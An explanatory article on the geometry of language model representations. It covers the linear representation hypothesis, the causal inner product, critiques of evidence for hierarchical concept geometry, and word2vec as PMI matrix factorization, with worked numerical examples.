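# The geometry of language model representations, and whether it is semantic or a product of limited resources

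## Vectors in a language model and two ways to describe their arrangement

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities using vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, often thousands long. The vector a model holds for one piece of text at one stage of the calculation is a *representation*, also called a hidden state or activation. The space of all vectors the model could hold at that stage is its *latent space*.

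Representations fall into regular patterns. Vectors for related words lie near each other, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle, and many properties of a text, such as being in French, correspond to a direction. Researchers describe these patterns in two ways. One description treats the latent space as a space of meanings, in which nearby vectors have similar meanings. The other treats the patterns as the result of a system with limited capacity having to keep many inputs distinct. The two descriptions may not conflict, and much of the problem is finding out where their predictions differ.

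### From a sentence to a prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the fragment "Thanks for all the", which a model might continue with "fish". The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models.

A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the four tokens become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These numbers are arbitrary labels that the model uses only to look up rows in a table, the *embedding*, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector has *d* components; *d* was 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and can reach tens of thousands in large models. In the simplest designs, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise word order would be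 lost.

The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. A layer does not replace a vector. It computes two corrections and adds them:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the *residual stream*. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It forms a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier tokens, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for attention with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The pronoun refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide", so the representation of "it" may carry aspects of both at this point. The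 feedforward part is a small two-layer network that transforms each token's vector separately.

The *unembedding*, which follows the last layer, is a second table with one vector per vocabulary entry. The model multiplies the final representation by each of these vectors to get a score, or *logit*, for every token. Suppose the final representation has only two entries, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three words, with unembedding vectors (1, 1) for "fish", (1, 0) for "help" and (−1, 0) for "the". Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives the logits 3, 2 and −2. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. This gives about 73% for "fish", 27% for "help" and half a percent for "the". Because each layer adds its output to the representation and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from every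 component of the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this decomposition.

Training adjusts all the numbers in the tables and layers so that the actual next token in a large body of text gets a high probability. The penalty, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the toy example, the loss is 0.32 if the next token is "fish" and 1.32 if it is "help". Training doesn't specify where the vector for "fish" should lie or what it should lie near, so the arrangement of the vectors is a by-product of improving the predictions.

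The simplest case is a model with no layers, which looks up a token's embedding and multiplies it directly by the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that, at best, such a model can approximate how often each token follows any other. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the full table of those frequencies would have 2.5 billion entries. With *d* at 512, the embedding and unembedding together have about 51 million. The vectors therefore record facts about how people use words, but in far fewer numbers than the full table would need. Both descriptions of the latent space, as semantic and as a product of limited resources, apply to this model.

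### Measuring an arrangement

Take four words with invented two-dimensional vectors: cat (3, 1), dog (3, −1), car (−3, 1) and bus (−3, −1). The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for cat and dog it is 3×3 + 1×(−1) = 8. It grows both with the lengths of the vectors and with how closely they point the same way. *Cosine similarity* removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. All four vectors have length √10, so cat and dog have a cosine of 0.8, cat and car −0.8. The *Gram matrix* is the table of all the dot products in a set:

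| | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| dog | 8 | 10 | −10 | −8 |
| car | −8 | −10 | 10 | 8 |
| bus | −10 | −8 | 8 | 10 |

This table is enough to redraw the four points exactly, except that the drawing may be rotated or mirrored. For transformers, this is usually no loss. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior (they leave aside a rescaling step called layer normalization). The individual coordinates therefore have no special significance, and it makes sense to study quantities that rotation does not change.

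*Principal component analysis* (PCA) subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. The horizontal axis accounts for 90% of the variance among the four words. Researchers use PCA to reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three for plotting, and the plot omits any variation along the remaining dimensions.

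A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a vector's entries that a researcher fits to examples to test whether some property can be read from the vector. With weights (1, 0), the probe gives 3, 3, −3 and −3, so it separates animals from vehicles without error. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not whether the model uses it.

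These tools do not all depend on the same properties of the vectors. If we multiply the second coordinate of every word by three, cat becomes (3, 3) and dog becomes (3, −3). Cat and dog are now perpendicular, cat is no closer to dog than it is to car, and PCA has no leading direction to find. The probe still works exactly as before, and the step from dog to cat still equals the step from bus to car. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes a general criticism of this mismatch. The hypothesis is that models encode features as directions. None of its usual formulations needs lengths or angles, but much of the evidence for it consists of cosines and PCA, which do.

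*Geometry* describes lengths and angles. *Topology* describes the properties a shape keeps when you stretch or bend it without tearing it or gluing parts together, such as whether it is in one piece and whether it has holes. *Semantic Topological Spaces*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard example of a doughnut, which can be deformed into a coffee mug. If the months lie on a circle, squashing it into an oval or a crumpled loop changes the geometry but not the topology. Cutting the circle between December and January, or pressing June and July onto a single point, changes the topology. Whether two inputs stay distinct is therefore a topological question, while how far apart they lie is a geometrical one. Much writing says "topology" when it means geometry, but some work uses the word in its strict sense, with techniques such as persistent homology, which detects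 holes in clouds of points. *Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2026) applied tools from computational algebraic topology to GPT-type models.

### The semantic description

According to the semantic description, relations between representations correspond to relations of meaning. *LLMs and Beyond*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, presents a strong version of this claim, that representations of meaning in latent space "provide the foundation for all that LLMs can do" and words return only at the output. Mabrok (2026) formalises the idea in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treating representations as points on a curved surface inside the latent space and measuring distance on it with Fisher information, a quantity from statistics. Roughly, two neighbouring representations count as far apart if the model's next-token probabilities differ a lot between them.

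Calling the geometry semantic can be a weaker or stronger claim, depending on the kind of meaning. Distributional meaning is a word's pattern of use in text. Referential meaning is the word's connection to things in the world. Functional meaning is the role a representation plays in what the system does.

In the distributional sense, calling the arrangement semantic is a modest claim, because a model trained only to predict text will almost inevitably absorb patterns of use. Mabrok's distance is close to this sense, since it compares predictions and doesn't refer to the things that words stand for. In the referential sense, the vector for "June" would have to be connected with a part of the year, and not only with the other words that people write near "June". In the functional sense, the model would have to use the vector as one would expect for June, for instance to answer which month comes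 two months later. Evidence can support the semantic description in one of these senses without strengthening or weakening it in the other two.

### The resource description

According to the resource description, the arrangement results from the need to keep inputs apart with limited dimensions, numerical precision and training. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth, and expect them to be in very high demand. A single feedforward part typically has four times as many internal units, or neurons, as the stream has dimensions. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, and they must pass their results through the stream to just as many neurons in later layers. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more than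 *d* features to encode must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) estimates an upper bound on the number of distinguishable directions in a model's latent space, and describes embeddings, unembeddings and features as sharing one pool of nearly perpendicular directions.

The weak form of this description is that these limits affect where a model places its distinctions. A model with ample capacity might give two unrelated features perpendicular directions, while a model with less capacity makes their directions overlap. The distinctions can still concern meaning, just as a map that abbreviates street names to fit on the page still represents the city. *LLMs and Beyond* emphasizes meaning but also appeals to capacity, attributing the expressive power of latent space to the very large number of distinguishable vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

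In the strong form of the claim, the geometry reflects only efficient separation, and observers read the meaning into it. This does conflict with the semantic description. But efficient separation doesn't determine which word gets which vector. If we reassign the four words' vectors at random, cat may end up far from dog, yet the distances between the four points stay the same, and a reader who knows the new assignment can tell the words apart just as well. A defender of the strong form therefore has to explain why cat ends up near dog. They could argue either that placing related words together itself saves room, or that people notice the clusters that make sense to them and overlook the rest.

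*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that separation could be the only pressure on the geometry. A useful representation has to be structured, so that what a system learns about one input carries over to similar ones, and selective, so that the system can still tell inputs apart. The paper derives a limit on how well a model can do both at once, which applies to any model in which similarity between inputs fades out at some finite distance. If that is right, similarity and separation compete for the same space, and an account of the geometry that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

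"Resource-constrained topology" is a convenient label for this family of claims about dimensions, precision and training, not the name of an established theory. Most of these claims concern geometry in the strict sense rather than topology.

### What would tell them apart

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a statement about linear representations is well defined only once it specifies a model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A claim such as "the months form a circle" needs the same details before an experiment could show it to be false. Four kinds of experiment could then provide evidence on the dispute.

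One can change the statistics of the text while holding the model's capacity fixed. Suppose somebody edits a body of text so that the names of the months no longer appear near words for seasons, weather and holidays, and trains a model of the usual size on it. If the circle disappears, the pattern came from the way people use those words, as the semantic description in its distributional sense predicts. This result is also compatible with the weak resource description, because the statistics also determine which distinctions are useful enough to represent in limited space. It is harder to reconcile with the strong form, because the model still has to separate the same number of words in the same number of dimensions.

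The opposite experiment keeps the text and changes the capacity, by giving the model more dimensions or storing its numbers with fewer digits. If limited capacity produces a pattern, the pattern should weaken as capacity grows. In the extreme case, every word would have its own direction, and the Gram matrix would have zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Patterns that persist in a model with ample capacity need another explanation. Width is hard to vary alone, because a wider model also has more parameters and usually predicts better. Separately trained models also do not share coordinates. Researchers can compare their Gram matrices instead, but only if they have decided that rotations make no difference and that stretches do. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state this kind of decision.

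Whether the strong form is correct may depend on the training objective. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* analyses a related case, in which neural networks develop their own code for passing messages. If the receiver must reconstruct the original input, under mild assumptions every optimal code gives the same message only to inputs that resemble each other. But if the receiver only has to pick the right input out from others, even uniformly random messages can be optimal. The strong form could be correct for a system with that second objective. Next-token prediction differs from both tasks. It rewards a model for telling two contexts apart only to the extent that their continuations differ, and a model that treats similar contexts alike will do better on text it has never seen. Next-token prediction therefore favours more than keeping contexts distinct, but only at the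 output. The layers in between might still arrange their vectors in any way that later layers can undo.

Finally, a researcher can intervene on the structure. They can take the representation of "June" in the middle of a calculation, move it one step around the circle, and check whether the model now answers as if the text had said "July". If it does, the model's later layers depend on the circle. If the answer stays the same, the circle may be a by-product that a probe can detect but the model does not use. The experiment needs controls because a large enough change to any vector will affect the output somehow, and the output has to change in the particular way the structure predicts. A success would support meaning in the functional sense, but explaining why training produced a circle would still require examining the text and the number of dimensions.

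## Directions, angles and distances

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a language model encodes features as directions in its latent space, and that the directions of several features add together. In the best-known example, from word vectors that predate large language models, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so one direction could represent the difference between male and female. If the hypothesis is right, reading or changing a feature takes only simple arithmetic. It probably doesn't hold for every feature (the months seem to need a circle). Even where it holds, the angle between two directions may not mean anything, and much of the evidence for the semantic description consists of angles.

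### Reading a concept and steering it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers were using "linear representation" in three ways. Some meant that the same vector separates the words in pairs such as man/woman and king/queen. Others meant that a linear probe can read a feature, or that adding a vector to a representation changes that feature in the output and no other. The paper shows how the three meanings are related at the last stage of the model, where each word's score is λ·γ, the dot product of the final representation of the context, λ, and the word's unembedding vector, γ.

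Park and colleagues treat a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays fixed. They define each concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, called counterfactual pairs. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

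Suppose these four words have the unembedding vectors king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes, so each concept has a direction among the output words. The male-to-female direction works as a probe because the log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king), since the denominator of the softmax cancels, which equals λ·(1, 0). The same holds for "reine" against "roi". Unlike a probe fitted to examples, the direction doesn't pick up accidental correlations. For example, if the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, a fitted probe for French might partly detect men.

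Steering needs a different direction. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 1, but it also raises "roi" relative to "king" by 1, so the output drifts into French. To change only the gender, we need a vector whose dot product with (1, 0) is positive and whose dot product with (1, 1) is zero. The vector (1, −1) does this. It is the direction in which λ moves when the context changes from "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England,", provided that the change affects nothing separable from gender. So each concept has two directions, one among output words for reading it and one among contexts for steering it. (Park and colleagues' name for the second is the embedding representation, but it has nothing to do with the embedding table at the input.)

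They looked for shared steps in LLaMA-2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, using 27 concepts such as singular to plural, country to capital, and English to French. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For every pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out pairs matched the direction far more closely than random word pairs did. The exception was the step from a thing to its part, as from "bus" to "seats". The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French passages of Wikipedia from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not. This is a fairly demanding test, since they had estimated the direction only from single words. The method works only for words that are a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two pieces, for example, so the word has no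 unembedding vector of its own.

### Why the outputs do not fix the angles

If two words have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hidden state is (2, 1), their scores are 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into 73% and 27%. The words' vectors are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.

Now multiply the unembedding vectors by the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The first word stays at (1, 0) and the second moves to (1, 1). To compensate, multiply the hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, which is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]. This moves it to (2, −1). The new scores are

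2×1 + (−1)×0 = 2 and 2×1 + (−1)×1 = 1.

Nothing has changed in the output, but the cosine between the two words has gone from 0 to 0.71. The same trick works with any invertible matrix, in any number of dimensions, because the two changes cancel:

(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ

If the upper right entry of A were 10 instead of 1, the cosine would be 0.995, and if it were −10, the cosine would be −0.995. Depending on this entry, the two words can have any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, with no change in the model's predictions. The training loss is also unchanged, because it depends only on the probabilities. This freedom is much greater than the freedom to rotate the residual stream, since a rotation preserves all angles.

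Equal steps remain equal after the transformation, as with the stretched word vectors earlier, and a probe still works if we transform it too. A distance that compares the model's predictions, like Mabrok's, is also unaffected. The function the model computes does not determine the cosine between two words. The cosine could still reflect how training tends to go, because training starts from random vectors and changes them gradually, which may favour some equivalent versions of the model over others.

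*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the surprising observation that ordinary angles in LLaMA-2 partly track meaning, with unrelated concepts close to perpendicular. The paper explains this with a mathematical model of language in which a concept's reading and steering directions often align. A steering direction has to be perpendicular to the reading directions of unrelated concepts, or steering would change those concepts too. So if each concept's two directions nearly coincide, the reading directions of unrelated concepts must be nearly perpendicular to each other. This explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it in a particular model.

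### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different way to measure angles. An *inner product* is a generalised dot product, uᵀMv, in which a matrix M sets how much each combination of coordinates counts. They call an inner product causal if it makes separable concepts perpendicular. The name can be misleading, because they impose this perpendicularity as a requirement rather than discovering it in the model.

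If M makes the reading directions of gender and language perpendicular, then multiplying the gender direction by M gives a vector whose ordinary dot product with the language direction is zero. A steering direction for gender needs this property, so M converts reading directions into steering directions.

To find M, they add an assumption about the vocabulary. Draw a word at random, with every word in the vocabulary equally likely. Learning that it is French should tell you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More precisely, take the steering directions of two separable concepts, Mu and Mv, and compute the dot product of each with the random word's vector. The assumption is that these two numbers are uncorrelated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together, this means

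uᵀMΣMv = 0.

The causal requirement was uᵀMv = 0. Both conditions hold if MΣM = M, which gives M = Σ⁻¹. Other solutions exist because one can rescale each of *d* separable concepts independently. Park and colleagues use the simplest solution and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among them.

In the example with the four royal words, Σ is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and its inverse is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. The gender direction (1, 0) and the language direction (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but their causal inner product is 0. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), which is four times the steering direction (1, −1). The method works perfectly here because the vocabulary is balanced, with each sex appearing once in each language. If we delete "reine" and recompute the inner product, the cosine under it rises to 0.5, although the other three words have not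 moved. The causal inner product therefore depends on which words are in the vocabulary.

Using this inner product is equivalent to *whitening* the vectors, which means subtracting their average and then stretching or squeezing the space until the words vary equally in every direction. The ordinary dot product of two whitened directions equals their causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. Some exceptions make sense. The direction from lower to upper case had a noticeable product with every language pair except French to Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules about capital letters, whereas German capitalises every noun. The larger blocks of exceptions, among the verb forms and among the language pairs, are harder to interpret because these concepts often share words. For example, English-to-French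 and French-to-German both use French vectors, so their directions could be related even if the vectors were random.

The steering experiment doesn't have this problem. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the prompt "Long live the", which it was most likely to continue with "king", and added increasing amounts of the male-to-female steering direction. At the largest amount, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" had dropped out of the top five. Across a set of such prompts, adding the direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" over "king". The direction therefore has functional meaning, at least at the model's last stage, the only one the paper covers.

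### What else a cosine measures

Park and colleagues also computed ordinary cosines for the same concepts. In LLaMA-2 these worked better than one would expect from the mathematics, but in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, they failed to capture the relations that the causal inner product recovered. One reason cosines can fail is that a model's vectors often lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly around the origin, which researchers call *anisotropy*.

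Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes no prediction. In the earlier example, cat was (3, 1), dog (3, −1), car (−3, 1) and bus (−3, −1). Adding (0, 20) to each raises the cosine between cat and car from −0.8 to 0.96, and all six pairs now have cosines above 0.95. The differences between the vectors are unchanged, so the model still distinguishes animals from vehicles as well as it did before. Subtracting the average vector restores the original cosines in this case. If the vectors also vary much more along some directions than along others, they need to be whitened too. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) does both to Gemma's unembedding vectors before comparing them.

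The training rule gives one reason to expect such a cone. Each step moves the correct next word's vector toward the current hidden state and every other word's vector slightly in the opposite direction, in proportion to the probability the model gave that word. A rare word is almost never correct, so its vector mostly moves away from hidden states. If the hidden states have a common average direction, the vectors of rare words will tend to drift the same way regardless of meaning, and a high cosine between two of them may mostly show that both words are rare.

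Word frequency seems to affect the directions in LLaMA-2. One of the 27 concepts was how common a word is, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". Its direction had large ordinary inner products with many concepts unrelated to frequency, and much smaller causal ones. By contrast, the English-to-French direction had low ordinary inner products with the other language pairs, and whitening revealed a relation to the two pairs that begin with French. Word length can also interfere. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studied features that a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits representations into many directions, few of them active at once) had extracted from a language model. It found much better king/queen parallelograms after removing distracting directions such as word length.

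The problem is likely to be worst for languages with little training text. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, so the vectors of tokens that occur only in other languages received far fewer updates toward the contexts where those tokens appear. If the drift of rare words is strong, two unrelated words in such a language could have a high cosine, and a comparison between languages would partly measure how much training text each had. Limited training would then explain part of the geometry, as the resource description holds, but the geometry could still carry meaning. This possibility is a reason to subtract the average vector and compare words of similar frequency before treating a cosine as a measure of similarity in meaning.

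### Categories and hierarchies

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory from pairs of opposites to concepts such as "animal", which has no natural opposite. In the whitened space, the paper represents "animal" by a vector that has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all other words. The shared value is set to the square of the vector's length, so the vector has a definite length as well as a direction.

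A category with several members then has one vector for each member. In slides for the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) plot Gemma 2B's representations of animal categories as the corners of a solid, and call such shapes *polytopes*. A polytope is a *simplex* if no corner lies in the flat space through the others, as with a triangle or a tetrahedron.

The theory predicts that each step down a hierarchy is perpendicular to the level above. Moving a representation from "animal" to "mammal" should make it more specific but leave it just as much an animal, so the mammal vector minus the animal vector should be perpendicular to the animal vector. Likewise, the step from bird to fish should be perpendicular to the step from plant to animal. Park and colleagues report that the theory held in Gemma and LLaMA-3 when tested on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a hand-built database that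 arranges English words into categories and subcategories.

The right angles may be weaker evidence for the semantic description than their apparent match with a taxonomy written by lexicographers suggests. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on material that should not show the pattern. They first used emotion words and found that the vectors for joy were perpendicular to those for sadness, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They then filled each of five made-up categories with around a hundred random objects, and these categories also formed simplices with right angles between levels. Finally, they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model, and the animal categories still produced the same shapes.

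The emotion result is the weakest of the three. "Joy" and "sadness" occur in similar sentences, so it isn't obvious why a model that represents patterns of use would place them opposite each other. The other two results are much harder to answer, and it's fairly easy to see where they come from.

Imagine a vocabulary of only six letters in a space of six dimensions. In the simplified version of the argument, whitening turns them into six perpendicular vectors of length 1, whatever their arrangement was before. Golechha and colleagues declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a alone is a "lant". The blegg vector is the average of its members, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. A hierarchy with no meaning satisfies the prediction exactly. (They use the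 sum of a, b and c, which would give −2. The rule about lengths requires the average.)

Whitening can't make all word vectors perpendicular, because real vocabularies have more words than the space has dimensions, but it comes close. Two random directions in *n* dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√n, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. Whitening also fixes the sum of all squared dot products between words, regardless of what the model has learned. With LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine has to be about 0.015 if the whitened vectors have similar lengths. Since nearly perpendicular vectors are the default, only departures from that can be informative. New vectors falling outside the polytopes is also expected, because a polytope with a handful of corners fills almost none of a space with thousands of dimensions.

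Simplices could also come from the training objective. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews earlier work on *neural collapse*, in which a network trained to classify inputs places its classes at the corners of a simplex, and later work that found a similar structure in next-token prediction. A regular simplex keeps its corners as far apart as possible, so this would fit the resource description fairly well, though it wouldn't explain which concept goes to which corner.

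### How much of the hierarchy survives

Nava and Wyart ran a better test on Gemma 2B by comparing the true hierarchy with a false one. For true pairs of parent and child concepts, the cosine between the parent vector and the part added to it to form the child vector was near zero. When they shuffled the parents, the cosines moved clearly away from zero. At first sight this answers the objection, because the prediction fails for mismatched pairs.

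The bleggs also pass this test. If we pair the blegg vector with d, which isn't a blegg, the cosine between the parent and the added part is −0.5. The cosine is 0 for a true parent only because the parent's average includes the child's members. Shuffling the parents removes this overlap, so the comparison can succeed even for a made-up hierarchy. In Nava and Wyart's test, parent and child each use a random 70% of their words, which reduces the overlap but leaves much of it. The right comparison is with invented categories whose members nest in the same way, such as the nonsense categories of Golechha and colleagues, which also gave right angles. Right angles between levels are therefore weak evidence that a model represents a taxonomy.

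Another of Nava and Wyart's tests avoids the difficulty by using the vectors of single words instead of averages over categories. They took small binary trees of 15 words from WordNet and computed the Gram matrix of the words in each. If the geometry follows the taxonomy, the main directions of variation should divide the tree from coarse to fine. In an example tree of organisms, the first direction was roughly constant across the tree, the second separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Over as many as 5,000 trees for each starting word, the vectors matched the predicted directions much better than the same vectors with their words shuffled. This result held with and without whitening.

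This cannot come from overlapping averages or from the number of dimensions, since shuffling keeps the vectors and the tree and only changes which word has which vector. A graded nearness survives the objection, with birds lying nearer to fish than to flowers. Nava and Wyart themselves think this nearness needs no special mechanism for hierarchies, because a simple model based on how often words occur together reproduces it, along with the right angles between levels. That would make the hierarchy semantic in the distributional sense, but it would not show whether the language model uses it.

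*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some further support. It tries to recover WordNet's inclusions from embeddings without using the hierarchy. The method estimates a direction for each of many attributes, then counts one concept as a kind of another if it scores strongly on the other's attributes. The best F1 score, which combines how many inclusions the method finds with how many of its guesses are right, was 77.1 out of 100, for animals in a LLaMA model. The method made many errors, but it beat random baselines in every domain, which the test of right angles between levels did not.

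### Inside the model

The evidence so far comes mostly from the output table. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the intermediate layers, where a name of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", also has a representation. They used four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they used a linear map to approximate the model's calculation from child to parent (from "Osaka" to "Japan", say), then derived a direction for each parent from that map. They trained and tested on different branches of the hierarchy. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

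In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent in 52% of cases for research topics, 68% for places and 93% for organisations. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 36%, 55% and 72%, even though it had been trained on some of the test data. The researchers kept only relations that the model answered correctly, so these figures don't measure its overall knowledge. In prompts like "Paris is part of", they also subtracted the direction for France from the representation of "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany became a more likely answer than France. Such changes succeeded in 67% of cases for places and 35% for research topics. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, was harder to steer. In a comparison limited to items that all four models answered correctly, the changes succeeded in only 12% of its cases for organisms. The directions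 still identified the right parent 80% of the time there, so much of the information that a probe could find did not control the answer.

Scores were best when the maps used only 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. The same gap appeared when Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and applied it to another. The map often still identified parents quite well, but interventions worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Largely different directions affect predictions about places and predictions about people. This fits poorly with the idea that the model uses a single taxonomy for everything.

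Sakata and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape across domains, using persistent homology, which detects holes in clouds of points. Distances between two hierarchical domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5, while distances between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from sources such as film reviews were around 4.3. This is weaker evidence than the interventions because the hierarchical vectors had passed through the learned maps and the ordinary nouns had not, so part of the difference may come from that processing.

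Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared angles in middle layers with human judgments. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, and kept 32 scales. For Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, they computed a vector for each word by averaging its representations over four prompts, such as a request to define it. The axis for each scale was the difference between the two antonyms in a pair, averaged over ten pairs.

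Words' positions along each axis correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The ordinary cosine between two axes also predicted how strongly people's ratings on the two scales correlated. If the 32 axes had been perpendicular, any three components would have accounted for about 9% of their variance. The first three accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one.

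Kozlowski and Boutyline then shifted a word's representation along one axis and asked the model about another. Moving "piano" toward beautiful, for instance, should make the model more likely to call it soft. The cosine between the two axes predicted the size of this spillover. The spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale. Spillover is a change in the output, so it doesn't depend on how angles are measured. Ordinary cosines in these layers therefore carry information about what the model does, even though the outputs alone would not determine them.

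This conflicts with the causal inner product. Beauty and softness are separable in Park and colleagues' sense, since a diamond is beautiful and hard. Their method would therefore use an inner product chosen to make the two axes perpendicular, while Kozlowski and Boutyline think the angle between the axes reflects what the model has learned about how people associate the two concepts. A researcher needs the first approach to change one concept without changing the other, but it would remove the information about which concepts go together. Too few dimensions could also make directions overlap, but that alone would not explain why the overlaps match the survey.

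## How word co-occurrence produces shapes

Nava and Wyart reproduced part of a taxonomy using only counts of how often words occur together. The idea that such counts carry meaning goes back to 1954, when the linguist Zellig Harris proposed what researchers now call the *distributional hypothesis*, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. For simple models known as word embeddings, researchers can calculate from the counts what shape the vectors should take. The calculation gives a circle for the months, a rippled curve for the years and a distorted map for the American states.

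### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, a program from 2013, gives each word one vector that stays the same in every sentence. During training, it receives pairs of words that occur near each other in real text, mixed with random pairs, and learns to distinguish the two kinds. For each pair, it takes the dot product of the first word's vector and the second word's vector from a separate table for context words, then converts the result into a probability that the pair came from real text.

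Suppose a text contains a million pairs of nearby words, and that "winter" is the first word in 1,000 of them and "snow" the second word in 2,000. By chance alone, the two would form a pair twice. Suppose they actually do so 40 times. If training adds one random pair for every real one, the model receives 40 real winter–snow pairs and about 2 random ones, so the correct odds are 20 to 1. The model treats the dot product as the logarithm of these odds, so the best dot product is log 20, or about 3. This quantity is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words:

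PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that a pair consists of words i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the words separately. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg proved that for every pair, the dot product of the two words' vectors equals their PMI, minus log *k* if training adds *k* random pairs for each real one. Word2vec therefore factorizes a matrix, because it trains two sets of vectors so that their dot products reproduce the table of PMI values.

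The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to match every entry, which they never do in practice. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words. With one random pair per real pair, the trained model's loss was 31% from the optimum at 100 dimensions and 7% at 1,000. The proof doesn't determine which errors a model this small should make, and the arrangement of the vectors depends on those errors.

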